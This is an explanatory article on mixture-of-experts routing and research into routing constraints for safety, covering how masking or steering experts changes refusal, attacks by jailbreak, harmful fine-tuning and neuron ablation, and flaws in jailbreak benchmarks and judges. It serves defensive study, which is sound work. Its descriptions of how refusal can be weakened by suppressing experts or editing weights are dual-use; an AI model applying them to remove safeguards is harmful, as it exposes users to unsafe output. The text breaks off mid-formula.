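# Routing constraints for safety in mixture-of-experts language models

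## How does a mixture-of-experts model choose its experts?

A mixture-of-experts model is a large language model that uses only a small part of its network to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Like other language models, it passes every token through a stack of layers. In a conventional, or dense, model, each layer contains one large feed-forward network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router, or gate, which is a very small network that scores the experts and sends each token to a few of them.

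Adding parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tends to make a model more capable, but a dense model uses all of them on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it needs less computation per token than a dense model of the same size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, or about 3 percent, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

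Developers train these models, like dense ones, to refuse harmful requests. But the computation that produces a refusal runs through whichever experts the router picks. Routing constraints restrict that choice so that the experts needed for refusal reliably run.

### From hidden state to output

When a token arrives at a layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, the hidden state $x$. The standard router in open-weight models, as Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe it, is about as simple as a network can be. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant:

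$$s = W_r x + b_r$$

With $N$ experts in the layer, $s$ contains $N$ raw scores, the router logits. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, the routing weights:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Top-k selection then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call that set $S$. The remaining experts do not run for this token at all. Since the weights of the selected experts no longer add up to 1, the layer renormalises them, and its output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

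$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}, \qquad h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$.

In a layer with four experts, logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, and $k = 2$, experts 1 and 2 run. If the third logit increases by 0.2 and the others stay the same, experts 1 and 3 run instead.

| Expert | Logit | Routing weight | Weight in output | Logit after change | Routing weight after | Weight in output after |
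|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Expert 3 has replaced expert 2 because the increase of 0.2 in its score was enough to close the gap of 0.1 between them. Its routing weight rose by only four percentage points, but its share of the output went from zero to 40 percent, since experts that aren't selected contribute nothing. The same increase would not change expert 4's share, because it needs more than 2.5 to be selected.

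The details of routing vary between models. The implementation in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) applies softmax to all experts and renormalises afterwards, as above, while Yoon and colleagues apply softmax to the selected experts only. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two give the same result because the common denominator cancels. Other differences affect safety methods. DeepSeek-V3 replaces softmax with a sigmoid, and DeepSeek-V4 uses the square root of softplus. These functions score each expert separately, so the scores need not add up to 1, and a penalty written for softmax probabilities would need some rewriting. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 uses a fixed hash function instead of learned scores to map each token's identity to its experts, so those layers have no logits to adjust.

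The model repeats this process for every token in every layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects eight in each layer, which allows about 1.4 trillion possible sets per layer.

The router's main training signal comes from predicting the next token. This signal reaches only the experts that ran and does not reflect what the same token would have produced on another route. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which discourages the router from overusing a few experts. To test how well a trained router chooses, Yoon and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at the last layer, replaced the router's selection with 32 other selections of the same size. For 79 percent of tokens, the swap hardly mattered. On the 7 percent where the alternatives did worst on average, the standard route gave the correct next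 token a probability of 40 percent, and the best route tried gave it 61 percent.

The best of 33 routes, picked afterwards, will always look good, so the standard route's rank is more informative. On those difficult tokens, it ranked first 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent expected by chance, and in the top ten 37 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent by chance. The router therefore did little better than chance where its choice mattered. These were mathematics problems, not harmful requests, but the gap in the training signal is general, so there is no particular reason to assume that a trained router has found the best route for refusing.

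### Routed and shared experts

The experts described so far are routed experts, which run only when the router selects them. Many recent models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does. With $M$ of them, the layer output becomes

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} E^{\text{shared}}_m(x)$$

The shared expert began as an efficiency measure. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) explains that routed experts tend to learn the same common knowledge, and that a shared expert can store it once so the others can specialise. It lists the DeepSeek models from V2 to V4, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2, Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B and the GLM-4.5 to 4.7-Flash series among the models that have a shared expert.

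| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | yes |

The first four rows come from Yoon and colleagues, and the expert counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the training configurations in *CIPHER-MoE* (2026).

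Meng and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the shared expert the prevailing industrial choice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has none, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which adding a shared expert slowed the model down without measurably improving quality, so the developers left it out. A safety method that needs a shared expert therefore won't work on a fair number of current models unless one is added.

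### Why selection matters for refusal

Suppose that expert 3 in the four-expert layer is safety-critical, meaning that refusal depends on it. If a harmful request produces logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, expert 3 is not selected, and the model may well comply even though every parameter that safety training shaped is still in place. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, regard these models in general as vulnerable in this way. Citing earlier experiments, they argue that harmful instructions consistently activate particular experts, and that switching those experts off makes a model markedly less safe with its parameters unchanged. Refusal would then depend on whether the router selects those experts.

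Software around the model can change that selection at run time by adding 0.2 to the third logit, so that the model selects expert 3. This requires no training, but it works only while the software is on.

A developer can instead constrain the router during training. Suppose the original model gave expert 3 a logit of 1.6 on this request, and later training for some other purpose lowered it to 1.4. A penalty on changes in the routing weights for harmful requests would have kept it near 1.6. The constraint is then stored in the model's parameters, but it depends on whoever runs the training to include the penalty.

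The remaining option is to stop relying on the router. A shared expert runs on every token, so if it learns to refuse, it contributes to the output whether the router selects expert 2 or expert 3 for the last place. This makes the selection matter less but doesn't constrain it. Experiments are needed to determine whether one shared expert can outweigh the routed ones.

### Three attackers

Whether a constraint holds depends on what the attacker can touch. Meng and colleagues separate three levels of access.

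The weakest attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. This attacker looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The prompt may shift the router logits as a side effect, even if the attacker doesn't know the model has a router.

Another attacker fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen data. This takes very little data: Meng and colleagues use 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and Kim and colleagues mix 500 harmful examples into 5,000 ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues consider a customer who uploads data to a company's fine-tuning service, where the company runs the training and can add any penalty it chooses. Meng and colleagues consider an attacker who has downloaded the model and trains it privately, so nobody can make the attacker include a safety penalty. Both attacks are called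 harmful fine-tuning, but a defence against the first may not work against the second.

The third attacker edits the weights directly, without any training. In the version Meng and colleagues test, the attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, finds the neurons that respond differently, and sets them to zero. An attacker with this much access could also remove an expert or alter the router, and would not install software that adjusts the logits at run time.

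In Meng and colleagues' tests, an undefended Qwen3.5-35B-A3B complied with 5.8 percent of plain harmful requests, 31.9 percent of jailbreak prompts, and 53.2 percent after harmful fine-tuning. The rates for the older DeepSeekMoE-16B, also undefended, were 61.3, 70.1 and 94.1 percent.

### What the scores measure

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts the model complies with. Some papers instead report the harmlessness rate, the share that get a safe answer. The two rates don't always add up to 100 percent, because some answers neither comply nor are clearly safe. If a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful prompts, refuses 70 and rambles off-topic on the other 10, its attack success rate is 20 percent, and its harmlessness rate is 70 or 80 percent depending on whether rambling counts as safe. Meng and colleagues count rambling as non-compliance.

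Neither number means much alone, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on both. Evaluations therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that merely look sensitive, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. The rate of unsafe answers before any attack is also useful for comparison, so the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports it alongside the rate under attack.

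A more awkward problem is deciding which answers were harmful. Researchers have too many to read, so they use an automated judge: a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried all three on eight attacks against three small dense models. One attack translates the harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 percent by phrase matching, 62.7 percent by the classifier, and 2.7 percent by a language model following a written scoring guide. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 had just translated the request back into English, so those answers contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. On a different attack, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier found no successes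 and the language model found 37.3 percent, so the language model was not always the stricter judge. The study used only 50 requests per model, but that is enough to show a gap as large as the 93 points on the translation attack.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a single try works with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent tries works with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. For $p$ of 1 percent and 90 tries, that is about 60 percent, even though the model is no less safe than before. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison that rated one attack more effective than another, 89 percent to 31 percent, using the best of 392 answers for the first attack but only a single answer for the second.

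Chouldechova and colleagues also show how a judge with a respectable accuracy can invent a difference between two equally safe models. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected score is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, $\alpha$ is 0.5 for both models and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. On one model, the judge catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, for a score of 0.46. On the other, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, for a score of 0.60.

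Real judges can be right much less than 80 percent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing scores 50 percent, the widely used HarmBench judge was right on 45 percent of one model's answers to plain harmful prompts and 58 percent of another's. Accuracy over all answers should be higher, because the auditors labelled only answers that a different judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The false alarms still push attack success rates up.

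The papers on routing constraints measure safety with different judges and different prompts. Kim and colleagues report the share of answers that Llama-Guard-4, a classifier from Meta, labels unsafe. Meng and colleagues use GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to sort answers into refusal, compliance and unclear. Two runs of this judge agreed 98.1 percent of the time, which is evidence that it is consistent, but not that it is correct. Because the judges and prompts differ, a score of 5 percent in one paper and 10 percent in the other doesn't show which method works better. Comparing a model with and without a defence, under one judge and one set of prompts, is much sounder, though a defence that changes how the model writes may also change how often the judge errs.

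## Does safety behaviour sit in particular experts?

Any constraint that favours safety-critical experts needs a list of them. To make one, researchers usually run two sets of prompts through the model, count how often the router selects each expert, and look for experts it selects more often on one set than on the other. The sets might be harmful and harmless requests, or requests the model refused and requests it answered.

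Suppose that one expert runs on 9 percent of tokens when the model refuses and on 3 percent when it answers. In a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts, the average expert runs on 6.25 percent of tokens, so this one runs more often than average during refusals and less often during answers. That makes it a candidate for an expert involved in safety behaviour, but the count doesn't show what the expert does, and among thousands of experts some will have a gap like this by chance.

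### How SAFEx picks its experts

When Kim and colleagues claim that refusal depends on particular experts, one of the two studies they cite is *SAFEX* (2025), from Shenzhen University and ByteDance. The team collected plain harmful requests from public benchmarks, rewrote the same requests as jailbreaks, and added a group of harmless requests. For each group $X$, they estimated how often each expert $e$ runs:

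$$p(e \mid X) = \frac{\text{tokens in } X \text{ that the router sends to } e}{\text{all tokens in } X}$$

The count covers the model's answers as well as the prompts, which causes trouble later.

A single estimate depends on which prompts happen to be in the sample. The team therefore drew $K$ separate samples from each group, took the $N$ busiest experts in each sample, and kept only those that made the list every time:

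$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{top}}(X) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\left(p(e \mid X^{(k)})\right)$$

If $N$ is 20, an expert that ranks fifth in one sample and fortieth in the next drops out. The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method that keeps a variable only if it is selected consistently when the data change.

The last step compares the lists. The team infers that experts among the busiest on both the plain requests and the jailbreak versions detect harmful content. It infers that experts among the busiest only on the plain requests control refusal, because the model refuses most plain requests and far fewer jailbreaks. *SAFEx*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference, keeps these two groups.

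To check the detection group, the team trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on each expert's output to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These probes did better than probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. So the outputs of the detection group contain information about harmfulness, but that doesn't establish that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

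### What happens when they are switched off

To test the control group more directly, the team barred its experts from selection, so the router had to choose among the others, and then measured again how often the model refused plain harmful requests. The last column gives the intact model's refusal rate on the jailbreak versions.

| Model | Experts switched off | Share of all routed experts | Refusal before | Refusal after | Refusal of jailbreaks, intact model |
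|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 5 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Switching off 12 of 6,144 experts reduced refusal by 22 points, which is a large effect. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE also have shared experts, which kept running throughout, but their refusal fell about as much as that of the other two models. Shared experts trained in the ordinary way therefore didn't prevent the drop.

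The table only partly supports the team's conclusion that safety relies heavily on a small subset of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused more than 70% of harmful requests without its 12 control experts, so most of its refusals didn't need them. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate much further with every expert still available, so they must do more than divert tokens from these 12.

The experiment also lacks an obvious control, switching off 12 other experts. The closest substitute is a repeat on Qwen3-30B-A3B with a list of 15 experts made by plain counting, without the repeated sampling. Switching those off lowered refusal by 7 points. This is decent evidence that switching off just any handful of busy experts wouldn't lower refusal by 22 points, though it is a single comparison on one model.

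I would put less weight on the team's comparison with dense models.

Under jailbreak prompts, refusal fell by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. The team attributes the larger drop to the mixture-of-experts design, but the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters on each token, which could also explain the gap.

### Two opposite meanings of "safety-critical"

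Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, also look for "safety-critical experts", but they mean nearly the reverse. Their method, RASA, starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful intent: a plain request that the model refuses, and a jailbreak version that it answers. If either half of a pair behaves differently, they discard the pair. They then compute, for each expert $e$ in layer $l$,

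$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{successful jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused request})$$

and call the expert safety-critical if $\Delta_{l,e}$ exceeds a threshold. These are the experts that successful jailbreaks over-activate. SAFEx's control experts are busy on plain requests and drop off the list under jailbreaks, so their $\Delta_{l,e}$ would normally be negative.

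The expert that ran on 9 percent of tokens in refusals and 3 percent in answers could count as safety-critical in SAFEx, while one with the reverse figures could count as safety-critical in RASA. A routing constraint should favour the first expert, because favouring the second would push harmful requests towards the route that successful jailbreaks take. Using a RASA list in software that raises the scores of "safety-critical" experts might therefore make the model less safe. Liang and colleagues instead retrain those experts to refuse, so a jailbreak that reaches them no longer does harm.

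Kim and colleagues use "safety-critical experts" as SAFEx does, to mean experts that refusal depends on, but identify them more loosely. In their analysis of expert activation, they pick the experts with the highest routing weights on harmful instructions in the original safety-trained model, without excluding those with equally high weights on harmless text.

RASA's selection has a different weakness, which its developers report. In OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers of 64 experts, between 86 and 96 percent of the selections fell in the first four layers, and none fell beyond the sixth. But when Liang and colleagues averaged $\Delta_{l,e}$ over many batches of prompts, it was about equally large in every layer. The early layers dominated because their values varied more from batch to batch, and ranking noisy estimates tends to select the noisiest. Liang and colleagues suggest that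 jailbreak wording disturbs routing most in the earliest layers. That may well be true, but the position of the selected experts is weak evidence about where unsafe behaviour sits.

### Routing mostly follows the subject

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that are active across subjects. These experts could easily rank among the most active on harmful instructions, which would make them safety-critical under Kim and colleagues' definition. They could also enter SAFEx's detection group, because SAFEx never removes experts that are equally active on harmless requests. SAFEx's own plots show similar expert use on harmless and plain harmful requests. The problem is minor for Kim and colleagues, because their penalty is meant to preserve all the routing weights and doesn't need a list of safety-critical experts.

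There are also general reasons to doubt that experts have roles a person could name. *RouterInterp* (2026) applies an older analysis of Mixtral to a newer model, using the Pile, a large text collection divided into subsets by source. For most experts, each subset's share of the tokens they received was close to its share of the collection. The paper attributes this to each expert serving many small, unrelated kinds of text. It notes that experts might still specialise in features found across subsets, such as syntax.

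*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) traces expert use to the geometry of the hidden states. The router gives similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states, whether the similarity comes from subject, grammatical role, tone or something else.

The most direct comparison of subject with refusal comes from Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*. They measured how far two sets of routing weights, $P$ and $Q$, lie apart with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It builds on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

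$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{M_i}$$

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The result is 0 when the two sets are equal and about 0.69 when they have no expert in common.

Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same harmful request followed by either a ready-made refusal or a ready-made compliant answer. Routing differed less between the refusal and the compliant answer than between refusals of different requests. They also altered coding and translation requests to induce refusals. This moved the routing weights by 0.035 in one domain and 0.010 in the other, while switching between coding and translation moved them much further. Finally, they paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same topic and structure. Routing diverged by 0.101 for these pairs,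 compared with 0.236 and 0.228 for random pairings.

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that the refusal signals inside experts differ from those in routing.

If routing mostly follows the subject, lists of experts made by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones are seriously confounded by topic. *RASET* (2026) uses such a list, ranking experts by how much more they run on harmful queries than on general harmless instructions. Harmful prompts are disproportionately about weapons, drugs and fraud, so an expert that runs more on them may simply handle chemistry or banking. SAFEx partly avoids this because its jailbreaks carry the same requests as its plain prompts, but a jailbreak also adds a lot of other text around the request.

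A small average shift in routing can still hide an important change. When expert 3 replaced expert 2 in the four-expert layer described earlier, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routing weights before and after was only about 0.001, well below anything Zhang and colleagues report, yet 40 percent of the output came from a different expert. Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap between the eight top-ranked experts, which would reveal such a swap, and found it higher for the same request than across requests. But one or two experts can change even when the overlap is high, and SAFEx's claim is about 12 experts spread over 48 layers.

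### A closer look at Mixtral

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, examined Mixtral 8x7B, one of SAFEx's four models, and found safety behaviour less concentrated in particular experts. The model has 32 layers of eight experts, 256 in all, and selects two in each layer. Siddiky ran ten harmless and ten harmful prompts through it and scored every expert in two ways. The first score is the expert's share of the selections in its layer. The second is gradient-based and measures how strongly the model's error in predicting the text responds to small changes in the expert's router parameters.

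Expert use was broad by the first score, with many experts each taking a small share. The top 151 experts covered 80 percent of the total on an average harmless prompt, and the top 154 did on an average harmful one. Perfectly even use would require 205. By the gradient score, 52 experts were enough for a harmless prompt and 58 for a harmful one. Selection was most uneven around layers 8 to 15, while the gradients were by far the largest in the final layers.

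An expert can therefore run often even though the router's preference for it has little effect on the prediction, so frequency is a doubtful guide to importance. The gradient score doesn't measure safety either, because it concerns predicting text in general.

Harmful and harmless prompts produced similar results on both measures. Siddiky set cut-offs by inspecting the data. Based on frequency, 216 of the 256 experts were classed as shared, 22 as favouring harmless prompts and 18 as favouring harmful ones. Based on gradient, 245 were classed as shared. With only ten prompts of each kind, some of the apparent preferences are probably due to chance.

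Siddiky then suppressed five experts at a time and ran 100 harmful prompts with and without suppression. In the table, an answer counts as a refusal if it declined the request or gave no meaningful help.

| | Five experts chosen by frequency | Five experts chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before | 24 | 34 |
| Refusals after | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from refusal to help | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from help to refusal | 8 | 3 |

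The two "before" figures come from the same unmodified model, yet they differ by ten, which is about the size of the effect. The changes on individual prompts are more informative. If suppression made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as the frequency result's 18 to 8 would then occur about 8 percent of the time, so that result might be chance. A split at least as uneven as the gradient result's 15 to 3 would occur less than 1 percent of the time, which makes that result fairly hard to attribute to chance.

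Strangely, Siddiky suppressed experts that run more often on harmless prompts, and refusals still fell. If the experts that produce refusals were the ones that run more often on harmful prompts, this should have left refusal unchanged. Perhaps some of the suppressed experts matter for refusal anyway, or perhaps almost any damage to Mixtral weakens it. The data can't separate these explanations because Siddiky didn't suppress random experts or the ones that run more often on harmful prompts.

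### From running more often to causing refusal

Even a real, repeatable difference in frequency may be a consequence of refusal. SAFEx counts tokens in the answers, and refusals contain many stock phrases. An expert that specialises in apologetic wording would therefore run more often when the model refuses, and SAFEx would put it in the control group even if it played no part in the decision to refuse.

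A necessity test addresses some of this. The experimenter disables the candidate experts and checks whether refusal falls, as the Shenzhen team and Siddiky did. To be convincing, the test also needs a comparison set of equally many experts from the same layers that run about as often, because disabling an expert that rarely runs changes little. The experimenter also needs to check that the model still works with the experts disabled.

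That last check matters because removing just a few experts can break a model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three of these "super experts" in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without them, the model repeats itself and can no longer reason. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text is about 60, which is equivalent to choosing each next token from 60 equally likely options. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) finds the same three experts and shows that masks based on how often experts run can remove them by accident. If a judge counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, removing a super expert would look like finding a safety expert.

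This probably isn't what happened in SAFEx. Super experts are the same across kinds of text, so comparing two kinds of prompt shouldn't single them out, and a model that only repeated itself would be unlikely to refuse 71.6 percent of harmful requests. But the main results include only refusal rates, so milder damage is still possible.

*SafeStart* (2026) suggests that milder damage can also matter a good deal. It studies methods that save computation by running fewer experts per token, none of which targets safety-critical experts. Simple truncation to about half the usual number of experts raised attack success rates by 13.4 to 36.0 percentage points. A method that skips experts only when it estimates that they contribute little still raised the rate on Qwen1.5 by 21.0 points at about 50 percent skipping. Refusal therefore seems to depend on how many experts run as well as which ones. Running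 the full number for the prompt and the first tokens of the answer eliminated the increase on Qwen1.5, so much of what determines refusal seems to happen by the time the model has written a few words. Counts of expert use over those tokens should be a better guide than counts over whole answers.

The two bodies of evidence can both be right. Routing may depend mainly on subject while a few expert selections still vary with refusal, and those few may matter disproportionately. SAFEx's results fit this reading, provided they aren't taken to show that refusal is located in the 12 experts. The contrary evidence does rule out inferring an expert's role from its selection frequency alone.

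For a defence, a sufficiency test is more useful. This means making the candidate experts run on requests the model would otherwise answer and seeing whether it refuses. Liang and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency, but on experts they had already retrained, so the results apply to their repair and not to the original refusal. SAFEx's masking results show that removing certain experts makes a model less safe. A routing constraint is based on the assumption that running those experts more reliably makes the model safer, which masking can't establish.

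## Can the router be adjusted while the model is running?

A sufficiency test requires a way to make chosen experts run. The most direct way is to change some of the router logits just before top-k selection, as in the earlier example of adding 0.2 to expert 3's logit. Since the model's parameters stay fixed, an operator can switch the adjustment on or off, or change its strength, between requests. If running certain experts makes a model refuse, the same adjustment can be used as a defence. It can also be used to make the model less safe, so anyone who hosts a model has to protect access to its router logits.

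### How SteerMoE picks and promotes experts

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, describe a method of this kind called SteerMoE. It starts with harmful questions from BeaverTails, a dataset in which people labelled answers as safe or unsafe. For each question, the team made a pair of texts: the question followed by one of twelve stock refusals, and the same question followed by the unsafe answer from the dataset. They ran both texts through the model and counted how often each expert $e$ in layer $l$ ran on the answer tokens. The expert's score is the difference:

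$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{refusal}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{unsafe answer})$$

The team preferred a difference to a ratio because an expert that goes from 1 activation to 50 has an enormous ratio, which may be mostly noise.

Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so the score can reflect the wording of the answers but not the subject of the question. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the single token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safe answers. SAFEx may also confuse refusal with apologetic phrasing, but the problem is clearer here. It may matter less for steering, because an expert that makes an opening apology more likely could be enough to produce a refusal.

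Fayyaz and colleagues recommend choosing how many experts to change by trying different numbers and weighing the change in behaviour against the fluency of the text. For safety, they ended up promoting between 5 and 20 experts per model and suppressing none. This is a little odd, because they favour suppression in their own discussion. Suppressing an expert still leaves the router plenty of others to choose from, while promoting one forces the router to use it for every token, including tokens it is unsuited to. As they changed more experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, fluency fell much sooner with promotion than with suppression.

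At run time, the software gives each promoted expert a score just above the highest in its layer, and each suppressed expert a score just below the lowest:

$$s_e \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \quad \text{(promote)}, \qquad s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon \quad \text{(suppress)}$$

with $\varepsilon$ around 0.01. (SteerMoE applies this rule to the logarithms of the routing weights. Those are the logits minus a constant, so the result is the same.) The other experts keep their scores, but their routing weights change because the softmax has to make everything add up to 1 again.

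### A small bias and a forced selection

In the four-expert layer from earlier, a harmful request produced logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, and expert 3 narrowly missed selection. Suppose a harmless request produces a logit of 0.4 for expert 3 and the same logits as before for the others. The table compares a bias of 0.2 with SteerMoE's rule.

| Request | Adjustment to expert 3 | Its logit afterwards | Experts that run | Its share of the output |
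|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | 1.4 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Harmful | add 0.2 | 1.6 | 1 and 3 | 40% |
| Harmful | force | 2.01 | 1 and 3 | 50% |
| Harmless | none | 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Harmless | add 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Harmless | force | 2.01 | 1 and 3 | 50% |

The bias changes the router's decision only when that decision is close, so the input can outweigh it. The forced selection has the same effect on both requests, regardless of the input. On the harmful request, the forced selection also displaces expert 2 and lowers expert 1's routing weight from 0.45 to 0.38, even though expert 1's logit is unchanged.

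But a bias is soft only while it is small. Adding 2 instead of 0.2 would make the router select expert 3 on both requests and give it 60 percent of the output on the harmless request, a larger share than SteerMoE's rule gives it.

*Routes of Reasoning* (2026), which reuses SteerMoE's rule to influence how models reason, notes that forcing is guaranteed to work only if the operator promotes at most $k$ experts in a layer and leaves at least $k$ available. If the operator promoted experts 2, 3 and 4 in the example, all three would tie at 2.01, and one of them would not be selected.

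### How much safer did SteerMoE make models?

Fayyaz and colleagues tested six models on four sets of harmful prompts. Three sets contain plain harmful requests, and the fourth wraps 60 requests in a well-known role-play jailbreak. The table shows the harmlessness rate, in percent, before and after promotion. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an older model from the same family as the classifier Kim and colleagues used, classified the responses.

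| Model | Experts promoted | Role-play jailbreak | TDC2023 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15 of 6,144 | 7 → 27 | 98 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20 of 256 | 12 → 17 | 74 → 77 | 66 → 80 | 82 → 86 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 5 of 512 | 93 → 97 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5 of 1,024 | 97 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
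| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 768 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 of 4,608 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The gain of up to 20 points reported in the paper's abstract comes from one of 24 cells, Qwen3-30B-A3B on the jailbreak, and amounts to about 12 more safe answers out of 60. The average gain across all the cells is about 2 points, and the median is zero.

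This is partly unfair to the method, because 14 of the cells started at 100 percent and could not improve. Eight of the other ten improved, and the average gain was about 5 points. Mixtral, the least safe model on plain requests, improved on all four sets. These results provide some evidence that promotion helps a weakly trained model, but very little about well-trained ones, because these benchmarks are too easy for them.

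With Qwen3, unless more than eight of the 15 promoted experts shared a layer, all 15 ran on every token, and the judge still marked about 44 of the 60 answers as unsafe. In that case, the failures didn't happen because the router left out promoted experts. Either other experts also had to run for the answers to be safe, or running the right experts wasn't enough.

The checks for side effects are thin. Before and after promotion, every model answered all 100 harmless questions containing alarming verbs, such as how to capture precious moments. The test identified refusals by matching phrases, and a set on which every model scores 100 percent can't detect much. Fluency barely changed. Fayyaz and colleagues don't report scores on knowledge or reasoning for the safety setting.

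### MASCing learns the adjustment

SteerMoE counts only the experts that run, so it treats an expert that always ranks just below the cut-off the same as one that always ranks last. The count also ignores the order in which experts run. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a small trained network, and the forced selection with a learned bias for each expert (a "steering mask").

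The small network is an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each token, it receives the router logits from every layer of the language model. It is trained with one label per sequence, which records whether the routing led to the behaviour the developer wants. For a defence against jailbreaks, the positive examples are plain harmful requests that the model refused. The negative examples come from 537 human-written conversations that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. Each conversation is cut off where the model first gave a harmful answer. Training takes about five minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

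The team then freezes the LSTM and uses it to find the mask. Let $B_{l,e}$ be the mask's entry for expert $e$ in layer $l$. Gradient descent adjusts the entries to minimise

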